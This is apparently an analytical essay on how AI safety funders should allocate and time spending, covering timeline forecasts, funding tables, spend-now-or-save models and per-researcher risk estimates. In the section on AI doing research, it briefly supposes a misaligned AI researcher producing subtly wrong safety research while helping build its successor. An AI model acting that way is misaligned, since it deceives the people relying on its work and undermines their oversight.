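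In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a different view from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the project's earlier *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's benchmark would predict. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released the same detail. The two sides are therefore partly describing different companies and different kinds of task. Scores on tidy tests could improve twice as fast while performance on messy research tasks, which make up most of safety research, improved slowly.

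Past accuracy gives the earlier dates some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but they don't establish how much earlier, because a forecaster can be wrong about the next 18 months of progress and right that the last few human skills will take decades to automate.

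The project's August forecast shows how much these dates depend on a single rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines coding uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and would put the automated coder around May 2028.

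If the threshold were 32 instead of 20, it would be reached about four months later. If the doubling time were 3.6 months instead of five, it would be reached six months earlier. The doubling time comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25, then 4 seven months later. METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, though it thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

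### How much money the field has

The most useful source for r is the *ai safety funder bulletin*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of what each philanthropic funder gives. Many of its figures are the compiler's best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400m | $1,000m | 2025 figure covers public grants only |
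| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 2026 figure doubles the first half-year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimated from $130m granted so far |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026 figure from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 2026 plan is $20–40m |
| Six smaller funders | about $30m | about $60m | Mixed |

These rows add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, so philanthropic funding may have more than tripled in a year, but the true increase could be smaller. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is more than half of the 2026 total, and the compiler did not know the size of its unpublished 2025 grants. If the $1 billion includes unpublished grants, some of the apparent growth comes from counting a kind of grant that the 2025 figure left out. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also uncertain, because its AI programme covers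 biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

Some money appears twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and another funder in the list gives through Manifund, an online grant platform that is also listed. Adding the amounts that recipients report would cause more double counting. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers, and all three are already in the bulletin. Adding Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which AI companies and philanthropies set up in 2023 and which holds over $10 million, would also count money twice, because its donors include Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, who also finances the Survival and Flourishing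 Fund.

Government money is harder to add up. The £27 million that AISI announced for alignment research came from an international coalition, so it overstates the British government's contribution. It is also the total for a first round of awards, of up to £1 million each, and treating it as an annual budget assumes a similar round every year.

None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, although r should include all relevant work, whoever pays for it. If companies spent as much as philanthropists on technical research, r for technical research would double and the value of an extra dollar there would halve. The value of an extra dollar for policy work would not change, so leaving out company spending overstates the value of extra technical research funding relative to policy funding.

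### Who does the work

The bulletin also counts grantmaking staff. Coefficient Giving has 70 people working on AI safety, or about $14 million of expected 2026 grants per person. The OpenAI Foundation has two, or $125 million per person. A grantmaker with that much to give can't examine many small projects. Coefficient Giving's 226 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund's 234 grants averaged about $26,000. For a new researcher who needs $30,000, the relevant budget is the few million dollars that Manifund and similar funds give, and the marginal return on that money could be much higher than the field's $1.8 billion suggests.

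Staff counts are patchier. In a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate. The researchers work out which policies would be good, and the advocates try to get governments to adopt them. The review's summary puts funding for this kind of implementation work at less than 10 per cent of the funding for all safety research.

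Dickens suggests that cost-effectiveness may scale with the inverse of the amount invested, which is similar to the 1/z rule. If so, and if the field's research and advocacy were otherwise alike, an extra dollar for advocacy would do more than ten times as much good as an extra dollar for research, and an extra advocate would do three times as much good as an extra governance researcher.

Those multiples are too generous to rely on. Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure the split between research and policy work. He also says that companies lobby against safety regulation, which makes each dollar of advocacy less effective and so lowers k. His evidence supports the weaker claim that the next dollar is better spent on research only if doubling the resources for research does several times as much good as doubling those for advocacy.

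The review is also relevant to the growth model, which compares past work on early and late arrival. According to Dickens, much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, even though forecasts give it a 25 to 75 per cent chance of arriving within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, the field has still put more into late arrival than early arrival, as the researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute believed it had in 2015.

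### When AI systems do the research

Budgets and staff counts could badly understate r if AI systems do much of the later safety research. Suppose people will have done 5,000 researcher-years of work by the time they need a solution. One more year adds 0.02 per cent to that total. If AI systems contribute the equivalent of another 45,000 years, the extra year adds 0.002 per cent, so its value under the 1/z rule falls tenfold.

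The fall is much smaller if the AI labour is uncertain, because the funder has to average 1/r. If AI systems are equally likely to contribute those 45,000 years or nothing, the average is ½ × 1/5,000 + ½ × 1/50,000, or 0.00011. That is 55 per cent of what it would be if there were certain to be no AI labour. Ten-elevenths of the average comes from the case in which AI systems contribute nothing, so a funder of ordinary safety research should mainly consider what would be useful in that case.

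Work that makes AI labour more useful is an exception. In the case with 45,000 years of AI research, a project that raised its productivity by 0.1 per cent would add the equivalent of 45 years. If one person could complete that project in a year, they would achieve 45 times as much as they would in a year of ordinary research. Better methods of checking research done by AI systems might qualify, as might anything that lets people hand research over to them sooner. This is the same as the growth effect from 2015, except that the work attracts machines instead of people.

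AI labour also has to arrive in time. Kokotajlo's August figures give a rough idea of the timing if safety researchers get the same uplift as software engineers. Over the 21 months in which uplift rises from 2 to 20, each researcher would do work that would take about 12.6 years without AI, nearly half of it in the last five months. Coding is only part of research, so the real gain would probably be smaller, but much of it would still come late. If a catastrophe came a few months earlier than expected, or some experiments took a year to run, much of the AI labour in r would be lost.

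Evidence that AI speeds up Anthropic's overall progress is only indirect evidence that it speeds up safety research. AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Many questions in safety research, such as whether a system would still behave well once nobody could correct it, have no quickly verifiable answer. An AI that is good at the verifiable tasks might therefore speed up the development of stronger AI more than it speeds up safety work.

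People may also be unable to trust the results. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned one could produce subtly wrong safety research while helping to build its successor. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, thinks alignment might hold back even the automated coder, since poor alignment has already reduced how much AI helps engineers. If he is right, safety research that solved this problem would also bring advanced AI closer, which would raise p for early arrival and leave less time for other work.

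### The 2015 model with current forecasts

Cotton-Barratt's AI-soon scenario ends in 2035 and AI-later in 2085. With his medians, the direct-work model multiplies the odds by 15 (1.5 for relevance times 10 for total work), and the growth model multiplies them by 3. Results above 1 favour AI-soon.

If the November forecast is right that top-expert-dominating AI has a 35 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, human-level AI has at least that chance of arriving before 2035. Even if all the other 65 per cent went to AI-later, the odds would be 0.35/0.65, or 0.54.

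In the project's August update, Halstead's model put the chance of an automated coder arriving by January 2035 at nearly 90 per cent, which he reduced to 80 per cent because the model seemed overconfident. An automated coder would probably come before human-level AI, so odds of 4 to 1 may be too high for the 2015 definition.

For comparison, the second row of the table below shows an invented forecast with a median of 2050. It gives human-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving before 2035, 75 per cent between 2035 and 2085, and 5 per cent after 2085.

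| Forecast | Odds, p(S)/p(L) | Direct-work model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 median | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Invented forecast with a median of 2050 | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI before 2028: 35% | at least 0.54 | at least 8.1 | at least 1.6 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI before 2028: 65% | at least 1.86 | at least 28 | at least 5.6 |
| Automated coder by 2035: 80% | about 4 | about 60 | about 12 |

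With the AI Futures Project's forecasts, both models favour AI-soon. With the later forecast, their results differ, as they did in 2015. The direct-work model favours AI-soon for anyone who gives it odds better than 1 to 15, or a probability of about 6 per cent if the two scenarios are the only possibilities. The growth model favours it only at odds better than 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. The dispute between forecasters therefore matters mostly for work that is valuable because it attracts more work.

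A deliberate slowdown could also change the growth model's result. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that governments or companies delay human-level AI past 2035. The probability of human-level AI by 2035 then falls from 35 to 23 per cent, the odds fall to 0.30, and the growth model's result falls to 0.91, slightly in favour of AI-later. The direct-work result is still 4.6.

The larger results in the table are not credible as estimates, because they use new odds but keep the other ratios at their 2015 values. People who come to expect AI soon also start to work on it. If most of the new money funds work for early arrival, r(S) rises and the ratio of total work falls below 10. If that ratio fell to 3, the direct-work result for the 80 per cent forecast would be 18 instead of 60.

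### Where to put the boundary now

More than half of Cotton-Barratt's twenty years have passed, so dividing scenarios at 2035 no longer separates the best strategies. The AI-soon scenario includes advanced AI arriving in either 2027 or 2035. A three-year doctorate started in 2027 would be useless if AI arrives that year, but would be finished about five years before AI arrives if that happens in 2035.

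The total amount of work also differs between 2027 and 2035. If philanthropic funding stays at $1.8 billion a year after 2026, the field will have received about $4.2 billion from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027, and $18.6 billion by the end of 2035, about 4.5 times as much. If funding grows by 30 per cent a year, the later total is about 16 times the earlier one. Including money spent before 2025 would lower both multiples a little, and AI labour could raise them a lot. The difference within the old AI-soon scenario is now about as large as the tenfold difference the researchers saw in 2015 between AI-soon and AI-later.

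Moving the boundary to 2046, twenty years from now, would not help, because somebody who expects a superhuman AI researcher next year would put nearly all the probability before it. For a funder who takes the November forecast seriously, the end of 2027 is a more useful boundary, with 2035 as a typical date for later arrival. The odds of early arrival are then between 0.54 and 1.86, and the ratio of total work is between 4.5 and 16.

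The relevance ratio of 1.5 doesn't apply here, because with about a year left, a grant may not produce anything in time. Suppose only a fifth of the work from a typical new grant would be finished and useful by the end of 2027, while four-fifths would still count in 2035. The relevance ratio is then 0.25, and the direct-work model gives a result between 0.6 and about 7.5. For a grant to people who could start tomorrow and finish everything in time, the ratio is 1.25 and the result is between 3 and 37. A funder who can find such people should usually fund them to prepare for early arrival. For slower projects, the choice depends on which end of the forecast she believes and how fast she expects the field to grow.

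## Spending now or later

Every comparison so far has assumed that the funder spends her next million straight away. She could also invest it and give a larger sum later, when people understand AI better. But by then other donors may have funded the best opportunities, or advanced AI may already have arrived. To decide whether to wait, she has to compare the value of a dollar spent at different dates.

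### Which work should come first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) treats near-sightedness as the main reason to wait. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

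Other kinds of work are less valuable if done later. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, the people in it should find out early. Training is useful for the rest of a career, so it should also come early. Growth has the largest effect in Ord's account, because an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. But he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

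He was least sure about research that has to happen in sequence, just as builders must build one storey of a skyscraper before they can start the next. Such work has to start early, but the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

Ord therefore recommended a decade of setting direction, training and growth before direct research. He thought some research was still worth doing immediately because it would show whether the risk was credible, win academic respect and help with fundraising. His plan relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050. The preparatory decade ended in 2024, and many forecasters now expect advanced AI well before 2040.

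Cotton-Barratt replied that an uncertain deadline strengthens the case for early direct work, perhaps enough to outweigh the extra leverage of growth. In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord started from the same uncertainty and said it matters even more for the community's portfolio than for one person's plans.

### Interest against the deadline

A funder who waits to spend money on AI safety risks spending it too late. Suppose advanced AI will arrive at the end of either 2027 or 2028, and only safety work finished by then will help. A funder can spend $1 million at the start of 2027, or invest it for a year and spend the proceeds in 2028. Money spent in 2027 helps in either case, but money invested for a year helps only if AI arrives in 2028.

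Let i be the investment return after inflation and h the chance that AI arrives in 2027. If a dollar of work does the same good in either case, waiting multiplies the expected benefit by

(1 + i) × (1 − h).

| Return, i | h = 5% | h = 10% | h = 30% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 1.14 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

At a 20 per cent return, she should spend now if h is above about 17 per cent. If she accepts the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will dominate top experts before 2028, her investment would have to return 54 to 186 per cent in a year to justify the delay.

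The 1/z rule makes waiting even less attractive. If philanthropic funding stays steady, as assumed earlier, the field's total grows from about $4.2 billion at the end of 2027 to $6 billion a year later. An extra dollar therefore does 1.43 times as much good in the early case, and the break-even chance falls from 17 to 12 per cent. This calculation quantifies Cotton-Barratt's reply to Ord.

Near-sightedness favours waiting. If another year of knowledge made each dollar of work 10 per cent more useful, waiting would be worth 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 in the 2028 case. Without the adjustment for the size of the field, the break-even chance would rise to 24 per cent.

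### A model of the whole schedule

A large funder has to decide how much to spend each year, and each year's spending affects what is left for the next. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model to search for the best spending schedule. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. She can save the money or spend it on research or influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how AI develops, whether through personal connections or legislation.

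With the central guesses, the three stocks change each year by

- money: rM − x − y
- research: x^0.3 − 0.03R
- influence: c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here M, R and I are the stocks of money, research and influence, x and y are the year's spending on research and influence in millions of dollars, and r is the growth rate of unspent money. The factor c falls as more groups compete to influence AI developers. Research loses 3 per cent of its value a year as it goes out of date. Influence loses about half its value in 2.8 years, for instance because another company takes the lead, but having some makes it cheaper to acquire more.

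The exponents produce diminishing returns within each year, so doubling a year's research spending yields only 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as much research. Spending $100 million in one year yields 100^0.3, or about 4 units, while spending $10 million in each of ten years yields about 20 units before any loss of value. The exponents therefore give steady spending a large advantage in the model. Under the 1/z rule, by contrast, only the total at the deadline matters, so spending $10 million a year for ten years achieves no more than spending $100 million in one year.

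Research and influence combine into preparedness:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3).

This formula makes them partial substitutes. With two units of each, S is 2. With four units of research and no influence, it is only 0.73. The chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness,

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where l sets the steepness of the curve and S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds. As in Forethought's formula, each unit of preparedness adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success.

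Cook and Corlouer tried three levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI came in 2022 | Steepness, l | Extra preparedness needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 units |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units |

The model then averages Q over the possible arrival dates, weighted by their probabilities. It discounts later success by 2 per cent a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first. Users enter two points on their timeline, such as a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and 75 per cent by 2060, and the program fits a smooth curve to them.

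### The recommended rates

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most 3 per cent of their capital a year. They compared the best spending schedule with a slightly higher rate of 4 per cent, split equally between research and influence. The rates below are approximate averages for 2022 to 2030, and the figures in brackets are the gains in the discounted chance of success over the 4 per cent rule.

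| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

The last row gives ranges because the figures differ slightly between passages of the write-up. The gains are relative, so a gain of 15 per cent would raise a 20 per cent chance of success to 23 per cent. In most cases, the best schedule was also 5 to 15 per cent better than spending exactly what the capital earns.

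If AGI is likely by 2030, a funder should spend faster the harder safety is, because she otherwise won't reach the steep part of the success curve, where extra money most improves the odds. If AGI is likely to come in 2050, greater difficulty is a reason to spend more slowly, so that her money can grow enough to reach that part later. A funder with ten times the money should spend a larger share of it each year, because she can already reach the steep part.

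The model also gives the marginal value of money, which is more useful than the spending schedule for comparing programmes. The starting budget was $4 billion.

| Starting money | Discounted chance of success |
|---|---|
| $400m | 9.2% |
| $2,000m | 21.9% |
| $4,000m | 31.7% |
| $4,400m | 33.2% |
| $6,000m | 38.6% |
| $40,000m | 66.8% |

Between $2 billion and $40 billion, each doubling of the budget adds roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, so returns are close to logarithmic, although the equations don't assume this. At the starting budget, another $1 million adds about 0.004 percentage points, more than five times the value of the best programme in the earlier worked example, which used invented figures. The 0.004 estimate is probably too high because the model leaves out safety research that the funder doesn't pay for. Cook and Corlouer called this omission the model's biggest weakness,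 especially for people who expect AGI late.

Other inputs are fragile too. The model has about 40 of them, and Cook said he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The starting budget came from an estimate that effective altruist donors had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His company, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after the model came out. Without his fortune, the same method gives a starting budget of about $2.3 billion and past growth of about 7 per cent a year instead of 21 per cent. Less money and slower growth both lower the recommended spending rate, although when Cook and Corlouer tested 5 per cent growth, the recommended rate stayed above the actual rate at the time.

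A month later Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible. The best constant rate was then 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best choice was about 8 per cent before then and 6 per cent afterwards. He ran few samples, but for somebody unsure of the inputs the results are a better guide than the 35 per cent in the table. They also suggest that the 4 per cent rule was roughly right. One difference is that these runs allowed some last-minute spending once AGI was clearly near, and Cook thought the best rates would be higher without it.

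### Trammell's objections

Philip Trammell, an economist who has modelled how patient philanthropists should spend, reviewed the model soon after publication. He thought its approach was largely right for a funder who controls the entire AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond, which turns the problem into a game. For example, if she spends faster, another funder may save more and leave total spending unchanged. Trammell's own work treats the timing of philanthropy as a simple game, which he said partly explains why his conclusions differ.

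He also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. One concerns the optional "fire alarm", a final period in which everybody knows that AGI is close. The model uses an exponent of 0.3 for research spending before the alarm and 0.05 after it, to represent much worse returns in the last months. But the comparison depends on the unit of money:

| $100m of research spending | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
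|---|---|---|
| Measured in millions | 100^0.3 = 4.0 | 100^0.05 = 1.3 |
| Measured in billions | 0.1^0.3 = 0.50 | 0.1^0.05 = 0.89 |

If we measure the money in millions, it does about three times as much before the alarm as after it, but if we measure the same money in billions, it does almost twice as much after the alarm as before. No real decision should depend on the choice of unit.

Cook accepted the error but pointed out that the main results assume no spending after an alarm. The model also measures money in millions and starts with thousands of them, so the comparison wasn't reversed in practice. He proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the later returns by a constant, which would fix the error. On the larger objection, he thought treating the funders as a single actor was reasonable because they all want to avoid the same catastrophe. He had not yet gone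 through Trammell's other corrections.

His answer means the main table avoids the error over units, but the objection about other funders still applies. Two funders who both want to prevent a catastrophe can disagree about when it will come, and so about when to spend.

The qualitative conclusions are more reliable than the percentages. An earlier deadline favours faster spending, and the two-year example shows this without using any of the disputed equations. Steady spending is better than a last-minute rush if organisations can absorb only a limited amount of money each year. Funders were plausibly spending too little in 2022, but the simulation supports a moderate increase, not a tenfold one. The roughly equal split between research and influence deserves little trust, since Cook and Corlouer warned that other guesses about diminishing returns could easily change it.

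### Saving for the intelligence explosion

In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss the case for doing the opposite and holding most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that AI workers could by then replace people, which would remove the difficulty of hiring. They also argue that AGI is not a hard deadline, because money could still do good after it arrives.

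That last claim changes the two-year example, which gave money no value once AI had arrived. If shares in AI companies rise tenfold by the time AI arrives, saving does more good than spending now as long as a dollar spent after arrival does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar spent today. The investment also does best when AI comes early, which is when a saver would otherwise lose most.

Whether a late dollar is worth that much depends on what it is spent on. It can't fund research to prevent a takeover that has already happened, but if people keep control of advanced AI, it could influence how they use it. One defence of MacAskill in the forum discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* is that he thinks surviving futures vary enormously in value, so he cares more about improving them than about preventing extinction. A funder who aims to reduce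 the risk of catastrophe has less reason to save.

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published in August, disputes the financial case for saving. It reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give 5 per cent of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and it recommends 30 to 50 per cent instead. Spread evenly, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5 per cent a year and Manifund's is 9 to 15 per cent.

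Manifund's main argument is that future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so a donor who waits for the same shares to grow gains no advantage over them. In its example, a donor could provide $1 billion this year, half of all philanthropic funding. If she waits for her money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are preparing to give will have grown tenfold too. Once they start giving, her $10 billion will be 1 per cent of a trillion-dollar total.

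Manifund's argument for spending now is strong if returns diminish within each year. When total annual giving rises 500-fold, as in the example, Cook and Corlouer's exponent for research implies that the marginal return falls by a factor of 500^0.7, or about 77, so ten times the money would do only about an eighth as much good. But if only the total at a known deadline matters, as under the 1/z rule, other donors' money lowers the value of early and late dollars equally, and waiting for the tenfold growth does more good. The argument therefore holds only if the deadline is early or a field can use only a limited amount of money each year.

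Such limits seem real. Manifund notes that organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and that donors learn from evaluating past grants. A commenter adds that some work cannot be rushed, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear winter or building pilot factories. MacAskill partly agrees. He supports spending perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on opportunities available now, and thinks that spending which helps donors give more effectively later will often look best. He also worries that his case might fail if philanthropy can grow only through slow, real-world experience that AI labour cannot speed up.

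*We need unhobbled donors* argues that, because a flood of money is expected, current donors should start new projects and leave later, larger funders to expand them. In the model, a seed grant increases the number of good opportunities that later money can buy. A participant in the discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* offers to bet that donors will want to put far more money into the field within two years, but expects trusted judgement to remain scarce. On that view, a donor who publicly explains her grants also helps others give well.

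Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is already moving faster. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports larger grants and shorter investigations, and encourages organisations it trusts to consider bigger budgets for computing power and salaries. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This is consistent with the case for spending early, but a single grant of that size gives the funder fewer chances to learn as it goes than many small ones would.

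### Recruiting when time may be short

Ord's advice to build the field first looks most vulnerable to an early deadline. Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, defends it in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). She uses "capacity-building" to mean field-building that recruits people, for instance through courses, workshops and university groups. Someone who persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety may achieve more than by doing a little more research herself.

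Her evidence includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that her team funded as one of the four main influences on their careers. This shows that such programmes reach people who go on to join the field, but not how many would have joined anyway. The survey also left out people whom the programmes failed to influence.

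Bergal said short timelines are a problem mainly for work with much younger people, such as high-school students. In many other cases, she had seen people, even some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

That delay matters a great deal. Suppose somebody can spend 2027 either on research or on recruiting one researcher of equal ability, and AI arrives at the end of either 2027 or 2035. With the earlier totals of $4.2 billion and $18.6 billion, the 1/z rule gives the following values for recruiting, relative to a year of research:

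| Chance of arrival in 2027 | Recruit starts in January 2028 | Recruit starts in July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 65% | 0.87 | 1.4 |

A recruit who starts in 2028 contributes nothing if AI arrives in 2027, so research is slightly better at the higher probability. If the recruit starts six months earlier, recruiting is better at both probabilities. So Bergal's answer holds in this example if the recruit would not have joined anyway. If half of recruits would have joined anyway, the figures in the last column fall to 1.4 and 0.7, and the choice depends on the forecast again.

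The example also treats the recruit's later work as free. Someone has to pay the recruit's salary, so recruiting is worth this much to a funder only if the field has money but lacks good people. Bergal believes it does lack them. She thinks many people whom large technical and policy organisations are now hiring could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there. In 2021 she considered her team's capacity-building grants several times as valuable as technical ones, perhaps ten times, but she says the gap has since narrowed, and opportunities in technical research now look much better to her.

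## Estimates of how much risk extra work removes

Most of the comparisons so far have produced ratios, which can't show whether either kind of work is worth paying for. Someone choosing between AI safety and another cause, or a government setting a budget, needs to know how much risk the work removes.

### One more researcher

Daniel Dewey, then Cotton-Barratt's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a principled way to estimate the chance that one person who joins AI safety research will avert an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt had a rough method, related to his two-scenario model, and in 2015 they turned it into an interactive tool. It replaces one very hard question with four that they found easier to answer:

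- How large is the existential risk from advanced AI, given all the safety work that people will do anyway (q)?
- If the field did twice as much work, what share of the remaining bad outcomes would it avert (d)?
- How many safety researchers will there be when the risky systems arrive (N)?
- If one person joins now, how many researchers does the field eventually gain (g)?

The chance is then roughly q × d × g / N.

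Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) built these questions into a larger model in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. Their average answers were that the risk is about 5.4 per cent, that a doubling would avert 3 per cent of that risk, that there are 500 researchers, and that 2.3 researchers are gained for each one who joins.

1. Doubling the work averts 3 per cent of a 5.4 per cent risk, or 0.16 percentage points.
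2. That takes 500 more researchers, so each averts 3.3 in a million on average.
3. Under logarithmic returns, the first of the 500 achieves 1/ln 2, or 1.44, times the average, which is 4.7 in a million.
4. Counting everyone she brings in, the total is about 11 in a million.

The last step treats the other recruits' work as free. If a funder pays for all 2.3 careers, each one reduces the risk by only 4.7 in a million.

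Dewey and Cotton-Barratt expected the tool to be right to within a few orders of magnitude, and they suggested comparing its answer with one in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they have a lot of influence over the future, so anyone whose chance is much worse than one in 10 billion can probably use her share of that influence better elsewhere. A chance of 11 in a million is about 100,000 times higher than that threshold. But the test is easy for anyone who could become a researcher to pass, because most people are in no position to affect AI.

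All four answers are judgements. One user complained that he had been confused about one number and was now confused about two, the total risk and the effect of a doubling. Another pointed out that early work may be worth more than late work, since adding people can't always make work go faster. One of the tool's makers agreed that the tool left this out, but guessed that the error was less than a factor of ten.

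### The next researcher and the average one

In 2022 Jordan Taylor published a table of the value of a career in AI safety for people with different views on AI and the long-term future. In the original version, Taylor supposed that the safety community might have a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned. Taylor then divided that chance by the number of people in the field, so with 1,000 people, each is credited with a 100 in a million chance of averting disaster.

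A commenter objected that this is an average, and that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have. Taylor then added a correction in which the contribution of each extra researcher decays exponentially. The user sets the rate of decay by saying how much the field would achieve at half its size. A curve of this kind gives the following results:

| Share of the effect that half the field would achieve | Added by the last of 1,000 researchers |
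|---|---|
| 50% | 100 in a million |
| 70% | 38 in a million |
| 90% | 5.5 in a million |

This correction lowers Taylor's estimate, while Denkenberger and colleagues' factor of 1.44 raises theirs. The two are compatible because the factor of 1.44 compares the next researcher with the average of the 500 additional researchers who would double the field, while Taylor's correction compares the next researcher with the average of everyone already in the field, including the pioneers who did the easiest work.

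The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of total effort cuts the risk by some percentage, for example 5 to 10 per cent. Somebody else replied that a logarithmic curve misrepresents pessimists' views. An organisation of brilliant researchers might make AI safe even if each of them would have no chance alone. A pessimist could therefore think that today's field is achieving almost nothing, but that a hundred times as much talent, well organised, would have a real chance.

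A pessimist might think that the next doubling of the field would remove only 0.1 percentage points of risk, but that making the field 128 times larger, which takes seven doublings, would remove 30 points. No logarithmic curve fits both beliefs, because on such a curve every doubling removes the same amount of risk. A curve that fits the first belief removes only 0.7 points over seven doublings. One that fits the second removes about 4.3 points per doubling, which overstates the next researcher's effect by a factor of about 43. On her view, a small donor should probably look elsewhere, but a government that could pay for the whole effort should consider it.

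Taylor concluded that safety work looks extremely valuable unless someone holds a specific combination of confident beliefs, for example that the field will be well staffed but very unlikely to help, and that humanity will soon die out anyway. The conclusion is robust because the table includes the enormous number of people who might live in the future, which makes even a tiny reduction in risk very valuable. As another commenter noted, the same multiplier applies to work on pandemics or on grantmaking for the long term. It therefore can't establish that AI safety is the better choice, and Taylor hadn't tried to make that comparison.

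### Seven per cent per doubling

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, built a career calculator on the commenter's assumption. Hazem gives the default cut in risk per doubling as 5 per cent in the post but 7 per cent in a comment below it, and the results fit 7 per cent better. Lowering the figure to 3 per cent takes one result from $2.5 million to about $1 million, which is close to the three-sevenths expected if the default were 7 per cent.

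The cut is relative, so it means 7 per cent of the existing risk, not 7 percentage points. Suppose the field has 1,000 staff and the risk is 5 per cent. Doubling the staff would lower the risk to 4.65 per cent. One more person enlarges the field by 0.1 per cent, which is 0.00144 of a doubling, so she removes

0.07 × 0.00144 × 0.05 = 0.000005,

or about 5 in a million. Anyone who read the 7 per cent as percentage points would get 100 in a million, and the first doubling would remove more risk than there is.

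The result is proportional to the risk and inversely proportional to the size of the field. If the risk is 25 per cent, one more person removes 25 in a million. That person would remove a tenth as much if the field had 10,000 staff instead of 1,000. Hazem cites a count of about 1,100 people in the field in 2025. Denkenberger and colleagues had expected an average of 500 by the time risky systems arrive.

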